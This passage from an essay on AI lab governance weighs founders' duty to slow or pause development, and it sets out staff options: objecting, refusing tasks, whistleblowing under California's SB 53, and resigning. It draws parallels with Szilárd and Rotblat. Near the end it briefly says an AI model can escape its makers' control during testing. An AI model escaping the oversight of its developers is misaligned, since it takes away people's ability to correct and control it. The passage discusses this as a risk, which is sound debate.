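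Both companies have made some sacrifice, but neither has bound itself. Saunders thinks anyone in a race should write down the conditions under which they would stop, and have a plan for stopping. Anthropic had a written condition until February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI could publish its own first limit without waiting for anybody. Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they can make an "extremely strong case" for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). If he means it, he owes the public that case before each large training run.

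Saunders also argues that a lab has an option between racing and closing. It could stop trying to make its models more intelligent and put its people to work on products and on making existing models more reliable. He agrees that sending everyone home would be unrealistic and would not help. Even the middle option would be hard for a company with Anthropic's debts, and its rivals would overtake it. But founders who say they cannot stop still need to explain why they can't take this option, at least for a while.

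So a founder who calls for a slowdown has met only part of their duty. They must also slow their own lab as far as one lab usefully can, say in advance what would make it stop, and let outsiders check.

### Founders who have left

A founder who has left a lab cannot delay a training run. The physicist Leo Szilárd was in a similar position in 1945. He and Albert Einstein had written to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn him that an atomic bomb was possible, but by the time the bomb was ready, neither had any power over it. Saunders describes how Szilárd and other scientists petitioned President Truman to give Japan the terms of surrender and a chance to accept them before using the bomb. The petition never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known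 Germany would fail to build a bomb.

Former founders of AI labs have more options. They do not work under wartime secrecy, many of them are rich, and politicians listen to them. They can support binding rules and pay for independent evaluators or for lawyers to defend whistleblowers. They can also tell the public what the founders promised each other. Musk's failed lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. Founders who still own shares in a lab profit when it grows, so they have another reason to spend some of that money on making it safer.

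Many founders have instead started another lab. Musk founded xAI and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and both could say they were correcting what had gone wrong at OpenAI. If the race models are roughly correct, a new lab is a poor repair unless it is much safer than the others. Musk is also a founder in charge again, so he now has both sets of duties.

### What staff can do

Employees did not start the race and cannot end it by themselves, so they owe less than founders do. But they still have choices, and it makes sense to begin with those that require the least sacrifice.

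Workers can object even before they join. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice after a few candidates mention it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates will name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

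Objecting from inside can work too. When OpenAI was drafting its framework, Saunders and several colleagues argued that it should promise not to release systems at the "High" or "Critical" level unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made the promise, but the chief executive still decided whether a system was safe enough and could overrule the advisory group. An objection seems most useful while a policy is still a draft, before managers have to defend it.

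An employee whose objection fails can refuse a task, for example by declining to start a training run until the monitoring works. Refusing slows the lab down only if nobody else will do the task, but it also forces a manager to make the decision openly. California law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. This gives most lab employees little protection, because training a dangerous model is usually legal.

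Staff who want to report a danger have better protection than they had when Saunders resigned in 2024. That year he supported SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have made labs disclose their risk assessments and protected staff who came forward, even if the lab had broken no law and nobody had yet been hurt. Saunders criticised Anthropic for getting legislators to remove from the bill a new state agency that could have brought in experts, and OpenAI for opposing the bill without naming specific faults.

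SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gave whistleblowers much of what Saunders had wanted. It protects employees who report that their lab's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Employees need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they do not have to show that the lab broke a law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The lab may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. The largest labs must also send regular updates to anyone who uses their anonymous internal channel.

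The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents, so a capabilities engineer who discovers such a risk may not qualify. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or other violation, and federal law protects staff at listed companies who report that investors have been misled. Anthropic's employees gained the federal protection when its shares began trading in November 2026.

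Saunders thinks resigning is the safest choice for people who find they can no longer uphold their principles. He lists warning signs, such as being denied information, being isolated from power, and watching bad decisions go uncorrected. He felt that OpenAI's leaders had ignored the changes he suggested to them. After the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman, he didn't trust the old board to be able to govern or the company's leaders to act in good faith.

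But he also reports that many, and possibly all, of the people who had argued against releasing "Critical" systems have since left OpenAI. Each may have been right to leave, but the company lost the people most likely to object next time. Resigning therefore does more good if the person then does something useful elsewhere. Saunders planned to help governments or independent groups understand AI, because nobody outside the labs can check the labs' decisions if all the talent works inside them. Bengio, too, tells people who leave to continue the work elsewhere.

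Speaking publicly can reach far more people than a report to an official. Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic reached over 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). But speaking publicly also has the weakest legal protection, since neither SB 53 nor the older laws clearly protect an employee who gives internal documents to a newspaper. Saunders meant to leave quietly and spoke out only after OpenAI threatened his shares to keep him silent. Someone who has evidence of a specific danger should probably report it to the authorities first and go public if they do nothing, but a person who simply thinks the race is wrong has no secret to reveal and can say so straight away.

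### The man who left the Manhattan Project

Saunders likes to think that he would have followed the example of Joseph Rotblat, who helped start Britain's work on the atomic bomb and then joined the American project at Los Alamos. Rotblat was partly a founder and partly an employee. His one reason for being there was to stop Germany from being the only country with a bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. When he learned later that year that Germany had given up its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed home on Christmas Eve.

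Security officers suspected Joseph Rotblat of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his Manhattan Project colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. The project continued without him and tested a bomb less than seven months later. His influence came afterwards. He moved into medical physics, studied the effects of radiation, and in 1957 helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

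Rotblat's example supports leaving when the reason for joining has gone, and making use of the years that follow. But his decision was unusually clear, because he was racing one enemy and learned from a single fact that the race was over. Engineers at American labs are competing with several other American labs as well as China, and no piece of news is likely to settle the matter for all of them at once. They also have better reasons to stay than he did, since AI may cure diseases and some of them work on making it safer. Unlike Rotblat, who had to keep his reasons from his colleagues, they can say why they are leaving, and a public resignation might influence the people they work with.

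The two technologies also differ in when the danger begins. Apart from accidents, an atomic bomb harmed nobody until a government decided to explode one, so a scientist could help build it and still hope to influence its use. An AI model can escape its makers' control while they are testing it. The closest parallel from Los Alamos is the fear that the first test might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Physicists calculated that this was extremely unlikely, though Enrico Fermi and others kept checking until the day of the test. Saunders thinks even a one in a thousand chance would probably have been too high. Hubinger's estimate for AI is at least a hundred times that, although it covers a decade of work by every lab rather than a single test. No lab has a theory of its models good enough to make a similar calculation.
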